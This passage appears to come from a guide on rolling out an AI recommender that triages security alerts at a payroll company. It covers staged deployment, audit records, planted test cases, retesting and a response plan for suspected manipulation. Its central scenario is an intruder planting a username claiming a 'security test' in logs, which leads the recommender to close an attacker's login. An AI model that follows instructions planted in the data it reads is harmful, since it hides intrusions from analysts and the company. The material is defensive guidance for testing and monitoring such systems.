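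| Silent running | Read live alerts and write answers that analysts don't see | It stays within the limits for four weeks and keeps up during the busiest hours | It hides an attack that analysts found, or does clearly worse than in the replay |
| Proposals only | Show its answers to analysts, who carry out every action themselves | Analysts reject at least 90% of wrong test proposals and miss no more attacks than before | Analysts miss more attacks, or approve a wrong action on a critical system |
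| Limited action | Copy disks and isolate ordinary laptops, up to an hourly limit | The company has tested one further action through all the earlier stages | It acts outside its limits, wrong isolations exceed the agreed rate, or somebody suspects manipulation |

Few current models would pass the condition about planted text, since cover stories succeeded against even Gemini 4 in 17% of Canale's cases. If its model fails, the company could have software send an analyst every closure that depends on an outsider's text, and then test the whole system again. It would have to include the analysts' mistakes in that test and accept the extra work.

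Silent running tests whether the recommender can handle live data, but not how analysts will react to its advice. A month of it may also contain very few attacks. If there are five and the recommender catches them all, the upper limit for its miss rate is still 43%. The company therefore has to mix staged attacks into the live alerts.

The condition for leaving the third stage is also demanding, because Bono's analysts would have failed it. If the payroll company's analysts fail it, more training may not be enough, so the company could reduce the number of proposals or show analysts the logs before the recommendation. In the final stage, the company should start with a handful of laptops in one department.

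### Records, planted cases and retests

For each case, the company should store the full prompt, the versions of the model and instructions, the past cases and wiki pages that the software retrieved, every tool call and its result, the answer, the verifier's decision, the approver's name and what happened on the machine. Without the prompt, nobody can later tell whether the recommender received the planted username. The recommender must not be able to edit or delete these records.

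The records will contain salaries and mistyped passwords. *Security, Privacy & Safety*, part of a guide for teams that use AI to write detection rules, warns against hiding such data on the screen while storing the raw prompt on the server. The company should remove passwords before the prompt leaves its network and encrypt the rest.

After release, the organization should keep adding test cases to the analysts' queue to check the recommender and the reviewers together. If reviewers catch ten of 20 wrong proposals in a month, the true catch rate could be anywhere between 30% and 70%, so only a large change would be visible in a single month. The software must also keep test cases out of the recommender's memory, or the recommender could treat a staged benign login as a precedent.

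Reinvestigating a random sample of closed alerts catches different problems, because the sample reflects what attackers are actually doing. But attacks are rare among closed alerts, so a random sample can miss them. If the company closes 10,000 alerts a month and finds no missed attack in a sample of 380, up to about 100 of the closures could still be wrong. The company should therefore also select for review closures that relied on text from outsiders, involved critical machines or followed a search that found nothing.

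Each change needs a retest, but not always a complete one. For a small change, the team can start with a short set of known failures. A new model needs the full set, new adaptive attacks and another period of silent running. The team should compare the old and new versions on the same cases and look at every case that got worse, since an unchanged average can hide a new failure in the payroll case.

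The payroll company could run 50 fixed cases every night to catch unannounced changes by the supplier, and call an engineer if the results shift. *Security, Privacy & Safety* warns that without such monitoring, the first sign of a change may be an incident in production. The company should also withhold a second set of cases from the developers, who may otherwise tune the system to the test.

### When somebody suspects manipulation

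Suppose an analyst reads the portal's log a week after the attack and finds the username about a security test. The recommender closed the 02:40 login, and nobody knows what else it closed. The SOC could respond as follows:

1. Withdraw the recommender's permission to act or close alerts, and send new alerts directly to analysts.
2. Save the prompts, memory, settings and original logs before anyone changes them.
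3. Have an analyst investigate the payroll server from the original logs, without the recommender's summary, and contain the intruder if the attack is still under way.
4. Rerun the case with and without the username, several times each, to find out whether the text changed the verdict.
5. Search all stored logs for the same text, similar wording and other activity from the same source.
6. Review earlier closed alerts, including those that an analyst closed after reading the recommender's summary.
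7. Undo wrong actions, and remove false entries from the wiki and memory along with any notes or cases based on them.
8. Correct the weakness, add the attack to the test set, and start again with the replay.

The review in step 6 should go back to the first appearance of the planted text, or further if the company can't establish when that was. At 300 closed alerts a day, reviewing a month's 9,000 alerts for five minutes each would take 750 hours. Analysts should therefore begin with alerts about the payroll server and the administrator's account, followed by alerts whose prompts contained similar text, and then other closures on critical machines. They may find that the intruder had been testing different usernames for weeks.

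The company should rehearse these steps, including a night without the recommender. An intruder may plant obvious text to make the SOC switch the recommender off, then attack while two analysts work through a queue that normally takes ten analysts. Keeping the recommender's read-only searches available, without its verdicts, would reduce the backlog. The SOC also needs a list of people it can call in.
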